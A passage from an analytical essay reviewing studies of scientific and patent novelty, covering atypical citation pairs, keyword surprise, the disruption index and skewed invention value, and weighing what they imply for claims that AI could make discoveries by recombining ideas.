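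Uzzi and colleagues had already partly addressed this. They divided papers into 33 groups by conventionality and number of authors, adjusted for differences between 243 fields, and found that papers with high novelty were more often hits in every group. When they defined hits separately within each field, papers with both high conventionality and high novelty had the highest hit rate in 64% of fields and the lowest in 10%. Field differences are therefore unlikely to explain the whole association. But the checks used the same random networks, so the scores still partly reflect each field's citation habits.

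Magda Fontana and colleagues (2020) also objected that indicators like these track interdisciplinarity better than they track recognised breakthroughs. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics, which routinely overlaps with chemistry and engineering, so a paper in that area can be interdisciplinary without combining anything in a new way.

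The scores of Uzzi and colleagues do distinguish familiar from unfamiliar mixtures of fields. Only 40% of pairs of journals from different fields were atypical in the 1990s. *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* belong to different fields but had a score of 3,386, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Brain Research* had a score of −121. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) also cites a study of 9.2 million interdisciplinary articles, in which those citing statistically rare pairs of journals drew the most citations relative to other papers. So rarity seems to matter even among papers that all mix fields. This answers only half of the objection, because a highly cited paper is not necessarily a breakthrough.

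### Journal pairs and the ideas in a paper

In the cannabis paper, the atypical pair of *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* comes from one reference, an article about making and testing a mould toxin called aflatoxin P1. The cannabis paper is about making compounds, so it probably cites the article for its chemistry. If so, the pair is atypical because chemistry research appeared in a biology journal, not because the paper joined two distant ideas.

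A single reference can have a large effect on the score. In a list of *n* references, each one belongs to *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or a share of 2/*n*. If a paper has 20 references, one article from an obscure journal is in a tenth of the pairs. If all those pairs are atypical, that article is roughly enough to make the paper count as highly novel.

Wang and colleagues' own example has a similar problem. In 2004, Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann reported that they had put a microtome, a device that cuts very thin slices, inside an electron microscope. The microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, the microtome shaves off a slice, and the microscope scans the newly exposed surface. This is a clear recombination, since both devices already existed, and it helped researchers trace the connections between nerve cells. The paper cites 19 journals, which form 171 pairs, nine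 of them new. Wang and colleagues' score puts it in the top 1% of its field for novelty. But all nine new pairs involve *Nature Materials*, which had only begun publishing in 2002, so few papers had had time to cite it alongside anything in neuroscience. The high score is correct in this case, but it seems to be due much more to the journal's age than to the microtome.

Authors also choose references with readers and reviewers in mind, so a reference list can hide an unusual idea. Similarly, Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in reaching them.

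Most importantly for the first premise of the argument about AI, these studies can't show what share of discoveries are recombinations. They count cited journals, which doesn't reveal whether a paper reports a new substance or particle. Wang and colleagues note that not all breakthroughs come from new combinations.

### Unusual content and unusual data

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) distinguished a paper's content, measured by its keywords, from its context, measured by the journals it cites. Their data included almost 20 million biomedical papers and about 540,000 physics papers.

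Shi and Evans trained a model on the papers published up to a given year and used it to predict the next year's combinations of keywords or journals. The model places each keyword or journal at a point in an abstract space, so that items that often appear together lie close together. It gives a combination a high probability if its items are close together and popular. When they compared real combinations of biomedical keywords with random ones, the model gave the real one the higher probability about 98% of the time. They then scored each paper by how improbable its combinations were under the model.

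In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising combinations of keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% by citations. Papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were about four times as likely, and papers that were highly surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, with nearly half of them reaching the top 10%. The most cited papers often came from scientists who published for an audience in a field distant from their own.

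In biomedicine, surprise in a paper's cited journals was almost completely uncorrelated with surprise in its keywords. This is strong evidence that pairs of cited journals are a poor measure of whether a paper's subject matter is an unusual combination. The 1990 paper that introduced BLAST, a program for searching databases of genes and proteins, was in the 97th percentile for surprising journals but only the 15th for surprising keywords. Papers that won a Nobel Prize in medicine showed the opposite pattern, with high surprise in their keywords and below-average surprise in their journals. Shi and Evans suggest that this is because prizes come from disciplines, which undervalue work that crosses their boundaries. They may be right, but the result also fits Fontana and colleagues' objection that journal pairs are a poor guide to recognised breakthroughs.

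Surprising keywords don't prove recombination either. Shi and Evans give two examples of papers that were surprising in both ways. One described a new family of chemical compounds that glow when they bind calcium, and the other isolated endothelin, a previously unknown substance that narrows blood vessels. Both papers introduced new components, in the sense used for drugs and light bulbs, but indexers described them with existing keywords, much as patent examiners describe inventions with existing codes.

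Shi and Evans's results don't show that a machine could find valuable discoveries by looking for improbable combinations. They calculated their hit rates only for published papers, which leave out failed combinations just as histories of invention do. A hit rate of one in two among improbable published combinations is therefore little guide to how often a program would find a hit by picking improbable combinations at random. Their model learned to predict which combinations scientists were likely to publish, and the papers it gave the lowest probabilities had the best chance of becoming hits. A search that simply followed the model's highest probabilities would tend to miss these papers.

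Datasets are a more direct record than references of what researchers combined. Yu and Romero (2024), in *Does the Use of Unusual Combinations of Datasets Contribute to Greater Scientific Impact?*, studied social-science papers that together used more than 5,000 datasets from one large archive. The archive's staff link a paper to a dataset only if the paper relied on it heavily. Most papers used one dataset, and 8,836 used several.

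Among those 8,836 papers, the ones whose datasets rarely appear together had more citations. An increase of one standard deviation in unusualness went with 18.4% more citations after three years, adjusting for the number of datasets, the team, the journal, the field and how atypical the paper's cited journals were. Unusual pairs of topics mattered much less than unusual pairs of datasets, which suggests that the benefit comes more from combining particular data than from combining distant subjects. Smaller and less experienced teams used unusual pairs of datasets more often, whereas Uzzi and colleagues found that larger teams were more likely to cite unusual pairs of journals. The higher citations could also arise because better researchers both find unusual data and write better papers, and the study covers only one archive.

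### Comparing the scores with expert judgments

Citations are an indirect test of novelty, since a paper can be cited often for other reasons. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues (2019) instead used a website where biologists and doctors recommend papers and give them tags such as "new finding" or "interesting hypothesis". If a measure works, papers with these tags should score as more novel than papers without them. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uzzi and colleagues' measure agreed with the experts better than Wang and colleagues' did.

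Zhao and colleagues then ran a similar test on papers in *PLoS ONE*, with mixed results for Uzzi and colleagues' measure. Papers tagged as suggesting a new drug target had more atypical pairs of references than the comparison papers. Papers tagged as interesting hypotheses also had more, though the evidence for these was weaker. But papers tagged as new findings had slightly more conventional pairs. A new finding may be a new fact about a familiar subject, in which case we would not expect its references to be unusual.

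Several newer measures use text and keywords instead of references. Zhao and colleagues' review describes one that pairs a paper's research question with its method, and another that adds a language model to a network of keywords to predict new combinations. Their own measure uses the terms that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers. It calculates the distance between two terms from how rarely they appear in the same paper (75% of the weight), how different their meanings are according to a language model (7%), and how far apart they are in the library's classification (18%). A paper's novelty is the share of its pairs of terms that are among the most distant 10% of all pairs, so a paper with one such pair out of three scores 0.33.

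Zhao and colleagues conclude that their measure agrees with experts better than Uzzi and colleagues' does. The differences are small, however.

| Expert tag | Average score with the tag | Average score of comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting hypothesis | 0.157 | 0.135 |
| New drug target | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| New finding | 0.141 | 0.135 |
| Technical advance | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| Any of the four | 0.138 | 0.135 |

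Scores vary from paper to paper by about 0.1, so even the largest of these differences would help little in judging a single paper. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant in the main analysis, although they are with a stricter definition of a distant pair. Zhao and colleagues matched each recommended paper with a comparison paper five times and pooled the results. Counting each recommended paper five times probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

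Dates are a problem here, as they are with patent codes. The library adds new terms to old papers, so a 2012 article can carry a term introduced in 2020. Zhao and colleagues removed terms introduced after 2019, but they calculated how often two terms appear together using everything published between 1970 and 2019. The papers they scored date from 2007 to 2015. If a 2008 paper was the first to combine two subjects and thousands of others followed, the later papers make its combination look ordinary, so the measure may miss some of the most influential new combinations.

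## Whether breakthroughs combine distant ideas or replace a dominant one

Papers score higher on atypicality when they draw on distant fields. A scientist can also make a breakthrough within one field, by finding a better answer to a question its researchers already work on. In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue that breakthroughs often happen this way, and that combining distant ideas makes breakthroughs less likely.

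### Complements and substitutes

Li and colleagues note that papers have multiplied while breakthroughs have stayed rare. If new ideas come from combining old ones, they reason, a growing stock of ideas should have produced ever more breakthroughs. (Weitzman's model already explains why it might not, since research budgets limit how many combinations people can test.) They argue that the recombination view treats ideas only as complements, which are worth more together. Many breakthroughs are instead *substitutes*, which do the same job as an idea scientists already use but do it better, so scientists stop using the old one. Li and colleagues call this *displacement*.

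Their example is an imaginary microwave oven with a built-in television. The combination would be new, but it would replace neither microwaves nor televisions. They similarly expect that the further apart the ideas a paper combines, the less likely it is to replace any of them.

Other combinations do replace rivals, however. The laser printer combined a laser with a copier drum and took over much of the work of older computer printers, though it did not replace lasers or copiers. An idea can both recombine existing components and displace a rival, because recombination describes what the idea consists of, while displacement describes its effect on rivals. In Jones's growth model, for example, every advance is a new combination that replaces the best earlier one.

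### The disruption index

To measure displacement, Li and colleagues use the *disruption index*, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- *N*ₐ papers cite the paper in question but none of its references.
- *N*ᵦ papers cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *N*𝒸 papers cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

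The index is

*D* = (*N*ₐ − *N*ᵦ) ÷ (*N*ₐ + *N*ᵦ + *N*𝒸).

Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 20 cite only the references. Then *D* = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. *D* would be 1 if every later paper cited the new paper and none of its references, and −1 if every later paper cited both.

If the third group, the papers that cite only the references, grows from 20 to 920, the score falls to 40/1,000, or 0.04, even though people cite the new paper in the same way as before. A paper that builds on obscure work can therefore get a high score more easily than one that builds on famous work.

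### A negative correlation and a possible cause

Li and colleagues found that, among 41 million journal articles published since 1965, those with more atypical references had lower disruption scores on average. The pattern held across broad fields, periods and team sizes, and for both rarely and highly cited papers.

Atypical references and low disruption might go together only because some scientists like to cite widely and others like to overturn established ideas. To rule this out, Li and colleagues looked at 2,461 works that exist in two versions, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the references became more atypical between versions, disruption tended to fall. A 10-point rise in atypicality went with a fall of 0.009 in disruption (coefficient −0.0009), which is measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Most papers score close to zero, and 0.02 is enough to reach the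 top 5%, so the effect is not negligible, but it is small enough that a minor flaw in the measure could produce it.

One such flaw is that the score depends on the number of references. In one of their pairs, the conference paper had 11 references and the journal article had 47. If each reference had an independent 2% chance of being cited by a later paper that cites the article, about 80% of those later papers would cite none of the 11 references, but only about 39% would cite none of the 47. Leaving out papers that cite only the references, the score would fall from 0.60 to −0.23 with no change in the ideas. Authors who revise a paper often add references from other fields, which would also raise atypicality. The comparison holds the work roughly constant, but it doesn't separate the variety of the references from their number.

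Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) bases its case against the index mainly on this kind of growth. Li and colleagues respond with a second measure of novelty, the largest distance between any two fields that a paper cites, as judged by a language model. They again find a negative correlation with disruption. But the largest distance also tends to rise with the number of references, so this measure has the same problem.

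Missing data push disruption scores up. If a database has no record of a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them, so the score is 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. Li and colleagues kept only articles with complete records, which should remove the worst cases. A partly incomplete reference list can still make a paper look more disruptive than it is.

Researchers also have to choose how many years of citations to count and how to treat such gaps. Leibel and Bornmann (2024) warn that the many hidden choices in calculating the index endanger the credibility of research that uses it, and they recommend repeating an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices. In *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors doubt that the index captures scientific progress at all. A high score may mean only that a field has split into groups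 that don't cite one another, or that somebody has presented an old idea as new.

### An opposite result from two of the same researchers

Three years earlier, Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, reported that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to disrupt science. Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu worked on both studies, which used the journal scores that Uzzi and colleagues devised.

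The two studies differ mainly in how they summarised each paper's scores. The 2022 study used the median, so a paper counted as atypical only if at least half of its journal pairs were unusual. The 2025 study used the 10th percentile, so a tenth was enough. Li and colleagues say that the earlier analysis confused novelty with a lack of conventionality. This is a fair point about definitions, but it does not invalidate the earlier result.

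Both results could be correct if the rare papers that use unusual combinations throughout are disruptive and the much larger group that adds a few unusual references to ordinary ones is not. In that case, the papers that combine distant knowledge most thoroughly are among the most disruptive, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues conclude.

Lin and colleagues found that disruption scores take ten years or longer to settle, which further complicates the comparison. They expected early readers to cite a paper together with its sources, and later readers to cite it alone.

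### Ten breakthroughs that scientists named

Li and colleagues also reanalysed a 2019 survey in which 20 researchers in nine disciplines named 190 papers. They picked the ten that respondents most often named as disruptive and compared each with its most-cited reference, which they treat as the dominant idea it displaced. In this table, as in their study, a higher atypicality score means more unusual references, which reverses the sign Uzzi and colleagues used.

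| Paper | Most-cited reference | Citations of paper | Citations of reference | Disruption | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of DNA (1953) | A triple-helix structure for DNA | 6,311 | 118 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Fractals | An article on length, shape and area | 2,419 | 88 | 0.95 | −4.68 |
| Chaos (1963) | Convection in a heated fluid | 12,213 | 1,407 | 0.81 | 2.27 |
| Computable numbers (1936) | Gödel's incompleteness theorems | 2,700 | 229 | 0.71 | −13.75 |
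| Small-world networks (1998) | Milgram's small-world problem | 23,626 | 4,934 | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Transformer (2017) | Long short-term memory | Unclear | Unclear | 0.46 | Not scored |
| Topic modelling | A method for classifying text | 10,340 | 1,027 | 0.42 | −24.37 |
| Arithmetic in infants | How infants perceive number | 815 | 406 | 0.36 | −3.12 |
| Simulated annealing (1983) | The Metropolis algorithm | 24,395 | 24,156 | 0.29 | 17.36 |
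| Non-cooperative games (1951) | *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* | 3,491 | 2,173 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

(The Transformer is the design behind most current language models. The study's text and table give the citation counts for it and its predecessor in opposite orders.)

All ten papers have high disruption scores, averaging 0.58. But the survey asked for papers that disrupt science, along with papers that develop existing ideas, so the high scores show that the index matches the respondents' judgments about disruption, not that breakthroughs in general are disruptive. The interviewers also explained the two categories with examples that, according to Lin and colleagues, score 0.86 and −0.58, near opposite ends of the index. If they had asked for papers that brought distant fields together, the papers named might have stood out more for atypicality than for disruption.

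The ten landmark papers that *Nature*'s editors picked for the journal's 150th anniversary are a fairer test, because nobody had asked the editors about disruption. The nine in the database all had positive disruption scores, from 0.08 to 0.96, and only four had atypicality above zero. Several of the nine, however, reported something that nobody had observed before, such as the ozone hole or a new kind of particle. Later authors would cite such a paper without also citing its references, even if it had replaced nothing, because it is the original source for the discovery.

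The table raises a similar doubt about whether the index measures the replacement of a dominant idea. Only 118 papers cited the triple helix. Counting that reference alone, the DNA paper would score 0.96 if all of them had also cited the double helix and 0.98 if none had, so later authors had almost no way to give it a low score. The triple helix had been in print for only a couple of months when the double helix appeared, so it was hardly a dominant idea. The fractal paper has the second-highest score, and its most-cited reference is an article with 88 citations. By contrast, simulated annealing scores only 0.29, partly because scientists still cite the Metropolis algorithm about as often as they cite simulated annealing.

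Simulated annealing is also a clear recombination. Its inventors took a procedure that physicists had used to simulate atoms at a given temperature and applied it to problems such as laying out computer chips. The small-world paper is in the top 1% for atypicality. Five of the nine scored papers in the table have atypicality above zero.

All 17 scored papers on the two lists are more atypical than the averages that Li and colleagues report for highly cited theory papers (−39.9) and methods papers (−48.1). This is only weak evidence for the recombination view, because many of the 17 are old and scores tend to be closer to zero when a literature is small. But the comparison does show that the papers' negative scores are poor evidence that they were unusually conventional.

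### Turing's paper of 1936

Li and colleagues' main example is Alan Turing's paper. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable. To answer him, Turing had to define what counts as a mechanical procedure. He described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed list of rules, then proved that no such machine can decide this for every statement.

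Turing's paper cited seven works one would expect from a young logician: Kurt Gödel's 1931 article, two articles by Alonzo Church, one by Stephen Kleene, and three textbooks. Li and colleagues argue that Turing drew on work in his own field and made his breakthrough by challenging it, moving the foundation of logic from symbols to machines. The paper's disruption score of 0.71 fits this account. Its atypicality score of −13.75 adds little evidence, because the four cited articles form only six pairs.

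Turing's references show that an author can write a revolutionary paper without drawing on a distant literature, but he still combined existing ideas. He gave each machine a number, much as Gödel had numbered logical formulas, and adapted the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor had used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. These ideas were close to each other, and comparing pairs of cited journals is too coarse a method to detect their combination. Whether the machine itself is a new component depends on how finely we divide ideas into components, since paper, symbols and rules were familiar but nobody had used them to define computation in this way.

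Turing also did not replace Gödel's theorems, which logicians still accept. If anything, he displaced Church's definition of what can be calculated, which served the same purpose as Turing's but which many logicians found less convincing. The analysis compares Turing with Gödel only because Gödel's article has the most citations.

### Methods and theories

Displacement should be easiest to recognise among methods, since two methods can do the same job. In *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (2023), Erin Leahey, Jina Lee and Russell Funk studied 2,540 highly cited papers whose authors had written short essays about them. They used the essays to identify whether each paper offered a new method, theory or result. Papers with new methods tended to be more disruptive and those with new theories less disruptive, while new results made no consistent difference.

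Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 48,626 papers that had at least 500 citations, using a language model to classify them by their abstracts. Methods papers had an average disruption score of 0.032 and theory papers 0.013. Adjusted for field, decade and team size, the gap was about five percentiles. Theory papers' references were more atypical, but only by about one percentile.

The gap in disruption is plausible, because scientists who adopt a faster method have little reason to cite the slower one. They are more likely to keep citing an old theory alongside a new one. But disruption reflects a paper's effect on its rivals, and a method can displace its rivals whether it recombines existing components, as simulated annealing did, or contains a new one, such as a new instrument. Li and colleagues also left out 73,540 highly cited papers, more than half of the total, that the language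 model had classified as findings. These papers are the most likely to report a newly discovered substance or phenomenon.

Among disruptive papers, those with higher disruption scores were closer in topic to their most-cited reference. For example, a 1972 paper on identifying lichens refined a chemical test published two years earlier, and its disruption score of 0.31 put it in the top 1%. It may well have replaced the earlier test, but few people would call it a breakthrough.

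### New topics in nanotechnology patents

Some of the best evidence for local search comes from a study that doesn't use the disruption index. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) examined 2,826 American patents on fullerenes and nanotubes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Merging patents that shared both an owner and an abstract left 2,384 inventions.

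Kaplan and Vakili then used topic modelling (see the table above) to sort the words of the abstracts into 100 topics, based on which words tended to appear together. They counted an invention as starting a topic if the topic made up at least 20% of its abstract and its application came within a year of the topic's first appearance. There were 189 such inventions. To measure how widely inventors had searched, they calculated how many different patent classes the earlier work cited by each patent covered, and how distant those classes were.

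Inventions that started new topics drew on less distant and less diverse earlier work than other inventions. Wider recombination was associated with more citations from later patents, which Kaplan and Vakili treat as a sign of economic value. This second result is weaker, because only distance, not diversity, was statistically significant, and only when they counted all citations instead of asking whether a patent was in the top 5% by citations.

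Inventions that started a topic also tended to be cited more. With other factors held at their averages, they had a 7.2% chance of being in the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.4% for the rest. Still, only 20 of the 189 inventions that started a topic were among the most cited. Wide recombination raised citations directly but also lowered them by making a new topic less likely, and its total effect on citations was not distinguishable from zero.

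Kaplan and Vakili explain this with the idea from creativity research that people need deep knowledge of a field to notice what is wrong with it. Their results fit that idea but don't test it directly, because patents don't record what inventors noticed. Which topics count as new also depends on which patents are in the sample. One topic was reinforced golf balls, which already existed but were new among nanotube patents, and an inventor who put nanotubes in a golf ball was clearly recombining.

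Kaplan and Vakili use "local search" to mean the narrow recombination of similar knowledge, and they accept that in theory all innovations involve some kind of recombination. Their results therefore measure how far apart the components of a new idea are, not whether any of those components are new.

### Which claim suffers

This evidence does not contradict the ancestry claim, since Turing and everyone else on the two lists had precursors. It does not contradict the counting claim either, because neither the disruption index nor patent distance measures whether a discovery contains a new component. Even if every breakthrough displaced an older idea, all, some or none of them could be recombinations.

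This evidence weakens the sufficiency claim, mainly the version in which people find valuable discoveries by looking for distant combinations. More generally, if an idea is valuable because it does a job better than the dominant one, a searcher needs to know what the dominant idea is for and where it fails. A list of components doesn't include that information. However, searching among closely related ideas is more feasible because there are far fewer combinations to try.

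Li and colleagues conclude that AI systems are good at recombination but poorly suited to replacing dominant ideas, because they learn which things occur together and predict what is likely to follow. They did not test any AI systems, so this is an inference from how such models learn. It may be too pessimistic about replacing methods, because a program can often run an old method and a new one on the same task and compare the results.

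Turing's case supports one premise of the argument about AI but weakens another. His sources were standard works in his field, the kind that training data would include. But many routine papers in logic could have cited the same works, so a model that judged papers only by the sources they combined would have had no basis for picking out his.

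## The most valuable inventions and how unusual their combinations are

Turing's paper has had far more influence than almost any other logic paper of its time, and inventions are just as unequal in value. The first premise of the argument about AI concerns valuable discoveries, so it depends heavily on the few most valuable inventions.

### How much the top inventions hold

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top 10% of innovations captured between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the sample. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, asked the owners of German patents from 1977 what their inventions were worth. They included only patents that owners had kept in force for the full term by paying fees that rose steeply with age. Even among these patents,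 the most valuable held a large share of the total value.

In *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (2007), Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen estimated the Pareto exponent β, which is lower when the distribution's tail is heavier, at about 3 to 5 for patent citations and about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns. If a whole distribution were Pareto with β above 1, the top fraction *p* of inventions would hold a share *p*^(1 − 1/β) of the total value.

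| β | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 4% |
| 3 | 22% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 27% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 70% |

The estimates for citations match the first two rows, while those for returns are below even the last row. Inventions therefore look much more equal when measured by citations than by returns.

When β is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The sample average does not settle as the sample grows, because sooner or later a single invention outweighs many of the earlier ones combined. With β at 0.6, the total value of a large sample is on average only 2.5 times the value of its largest item. Real returns have an upper limit, but averages can still be unstable in any sample researchers could collect. This is also why Scherer and Harhoff warn that backing many projects does not remove most of the risk.

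A count of inventions is therefore a poor measure of their value. At most about 2% of American patents introduced a new technology code. If β were 1.1, those patents would hold 70% of the total value if they were the most valuable 2%, but almost none if they were the least valuable 2%.

Researchers often compare the average logarithm of value instead, which is more stable, but it too is a poor guide to total value. Suppose one group has ten patents worth $2 million each, and another has nine worth $1 million each and one worth $1 billion. Their average logarithms are almost identical, but the first group is worth $20 million and the second about $1 billion.

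### Lower averages and wider spreads

Unusual combinations could produce many of the top inventions even if most such combinations turn out badly. Lee Fleming found evidence of this pattern in patents in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001). He measured a patent's usefulness by its later citations, and its familiarity by how often and how recently inventors had used its technology codes, separately or together. Inventors who experimented with unfamiliar components and combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but their results varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

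According to AcaWiki's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, a summary of Fleming's paper, familiar combinations made results less variable, but familiar components did not. The summary suggests that the most effective inventions are very new combinations of components that inventors already use a lot. This gives some support to the second premise of the argument about AI, because training data would cover such components well. It gives less support to the fourth premise, because new combinations have the most variable results.

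Fleming's data include only patented inventions. If unusual combinations fail more often before they are patented, their true average value is even lower than he estimated.

Inventors may be able to avoid some of the failures. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that people who worked together had fewer very poor results and more breakthroughs than lone inventors. They attributed the fewer poor results to stricter selection of ideas, and the additional breakthroughs to a wider range of knowledge to combine. A search that produces unusual combinations is therefore more valuable if someone can discard the bad ones early.

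A 2016 study by Dennis Verhoeven and colleagues, described by Ke and colleagues, found a similar link to breakthroughs for patents that drew on unusual sources of knowledge. These patents were the first in their class to draw on a given area of technology and also the first to draw on a given area of science.

In *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge*, Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) followed the unusual journal pairs in highly cited papers from 1980. Twenty years later, the average pair was still unusual, but some had become standard and scientists had hardly used others again. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that probably nobody could have known in 1980 which pairs would catch on.

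Their data don't establish that. They chose pairs that were all unusual at the start, so we would expect the spread to widen as some became common. Even with a wide range of outcomes, an expert might have predicted some of them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Unusual attempts can be more likely to be hits without accounting for most hits, as these made-up figures illustrate. Suppose the value of ordinary attempts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unusual attempts have a lower mean, −0.5, but a larger standard deviation, 1.5, and make up only 1% of all attempts.

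If a hit is anything above 4, an ordinary attempt has about a 1 in 31,600 chance of success and an unusual one about 1 in 740, so the unusual attempt is about 43 times as likely to succeed. But if 10,000 out of a million attempts are unusual, those would produce about 13 or 14 hits and the 990,000 ordinary ones about 31, so unusual attempts would account for only about 30% of the hits.

| Value needed for a hit | How many times likelier an unusual attempt is to succeed | Share of hits from unusual attempts |
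|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 7% |
| 4 | 43 | 30% |
| 5 | 430 | 81% |

Whether the most valuable inventions are unusual combinations depends on the cutoff for "most valuable." A study that defines hits as the top 5% of inventions could find that nearly all of them are ordinary combinations, even if most of the very best inventions are unusual ones.

It also depends on the shape of the tail. The advantage of unusual attempts grows quickly in this table because normal distributions have thin tails. Suppose instead that ordinary attempts have a Pareto tail with exponent β, and that unusual ones have the same distribution stretched by a factor of 1.5 and shifted down by 0.5. At very high thresholds, the shift hardly matters, and an unusual attempt is about 1.5^β times as likely to succeed, even as the threshold rises further. That is 3.4 times if β is 3, but only 1.5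 times if β is 1. If 1% of attempts are unusual, they would then supply about 3% of the top hits when β is 3 and 1.5% when β is 1.

Unusual combinations would dominate the most valuable inventions only if the distribution of their value had a heavier tail. A wider spread alone would not be enough, and Fleming's finding of greater variability doesn't show whether the tail is also heavier.

### Patents with one unusual pair

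Among real patents, too, a group can have a high hit rate without accounting for a large share of the hits. In *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, Daniel Kim and colleagues scored pairs of technology codes by comparing how often they appear together with how often they would by chance, much as Uzzi and colleagues had done for pairs of journals.

Kim and colleagues could not use the most detailed patent codes to measure how unusual a combination is. If two codes each appear on 100 of 8.9 million patents, we would expect about 0.001 patents to have both by chance. A single patent with both codes therefore makes the pair look far more common than chance, even though it may be the first to combine them. The researchers instead added up the results for broader categories, so their scores measure how unusual it is to combine fields.

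They judged each patent by its median pair and its most unusual pair, and called it a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations after five years. Patents with mostly conventional pairs and one very unusual pair were the most likely to be hits. Patents that were unusual throughout were the least likely, whereas the papers with high novelty and low conventionality that Uzzi and colleagues studied had a roughly average chance.

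When Kim and colleagues chose cut-offs to maximize the hit rate in the best group, it reached almost 9%, though choosing cut-offs this way tends to exaggerate the rate. For main classes, those cut-offs left only about 0.1% of patents in the best group. Out of a million patents, 1,000 would be in this group and about 90 of them would be hits, compared with about 49,900 hits among the rest.

With looser cut-offs, about 7% of patents had a mostly conventional core and an unusual pair. Even if their hit rate had also been 9%, they would have accounted for only about 13% of the hits, similar to the share for papers. Another 18% of patents were unusual throughout and had a below-average hit rate, so the two groups together would have accounted for at most 31% of the hits. At least two-thirds of highly cited patents therefore had no pair that counted as unusual.

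### Breakthrough measures that include novelty

The text-based count of breakthrough patents that Jones used comes from the economist Bryan Kelly and colleagues (2021). Using text helps with inventions from before 1945, when inventors and examiners cited earlier work less consistently. But a patent qualifies as a breakthrough only if its wording was unusual for its time, so the count can't be used to test whether breakthroughs tend to be unusual.

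Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, partly avoid this problem by using a list of important inventions that other people had chosen. They identified 105 patents on inventions honoured by the National Inventors Hall of Fame and compared them with a random sample from 4.7 million American patents. For each patent they calculated three percentiles within its industry:

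- *p*₁ for citations in the first five years
- *p*₂ for the number of new keyword combinations in its text
- *p*₃ for the disruption index

They then combined the three into one score,

*M* = (α₁*p*₁^σ + α₂*p*₂^σ + α₃*p*₃^σ)^(1/σ),

where the α values are weights that add up to 1. If σ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average, so a high percentile can make up for a low one. As σ becomes more and more negative, the score approaches the lowest of the three percentiles. The σ that best picked out the Hall of Fame patents was so negative that the lowest percentile alone was a good approximation. In other words, a patent was likely to be in the Hall of Fame only if it did well on all three measures.

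This table shows the percentiles for some well-known patents, so each patent's score is roughly its lowest number.

| Patent | Citations | New keyword combinations | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced television system | 91.8 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Google's PageRank | 98.4 | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| 3D printing by stereolithography | 99.2 | 94.7 | 87.8 |
| Polymerase chain reaction | 98.9 | 80.6 | 97.3 |
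| Early digital camera | 98.0 | 89.5 | 64.6 |
| Atomic force microscope | 98.7 | 97.5 | 63.8 |
| "Lab on a chip" | 99.9 | 56.6 | 12.8 |

Most of these patents have many more new keyword combinations than is typical. The polymerase chain reaction patent has one of the less unusual texts, which fits the invention's history as an almost pure recombination. A patent can also get many citations without any new keyword combinations. One such patent, on a soybean variety, had 150 citations in five years, more than 99% of patents in its industry.

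The Hall of Fame result is the best evidence here that the most important inventions tend to be unusual, but it has weaknesses. Its judges typically honoured an invention almost twenty years after its patent, when they already knew how influential it had become. They were also looking for "groundbreaking" advances, so they may have favoured inventions that seemed novel.

Longer patents can also contain more new combinations. The highest count in the data is over 1.4 million, which would take about 1,700 different keywords. If the count includes pairs with a new keyword, a single new keyword in a text with 100 keywords creates 99 new pairs, so the measure would mix new components with recombinations.

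### Citations, market value and social value

Citation counts measure how often later patents refer to an invention, while market value reflects what investors expect its owner to earn from it. Social value also includes the benefits to everyone else and is much harder to measure. Distant combinations look better by some of these standards than by others.

Leonid Kogan and colleagues (2017) estimated a patent's market value from the change in the firm's share price around the day the patent was granted. If a firm received several patents on the same day, they divided the gain equally among those patents. This method can value patents that were never sold, but it hides differences in value among patents granted together, so it is a poor way to identify a large firm's most valuable invention.

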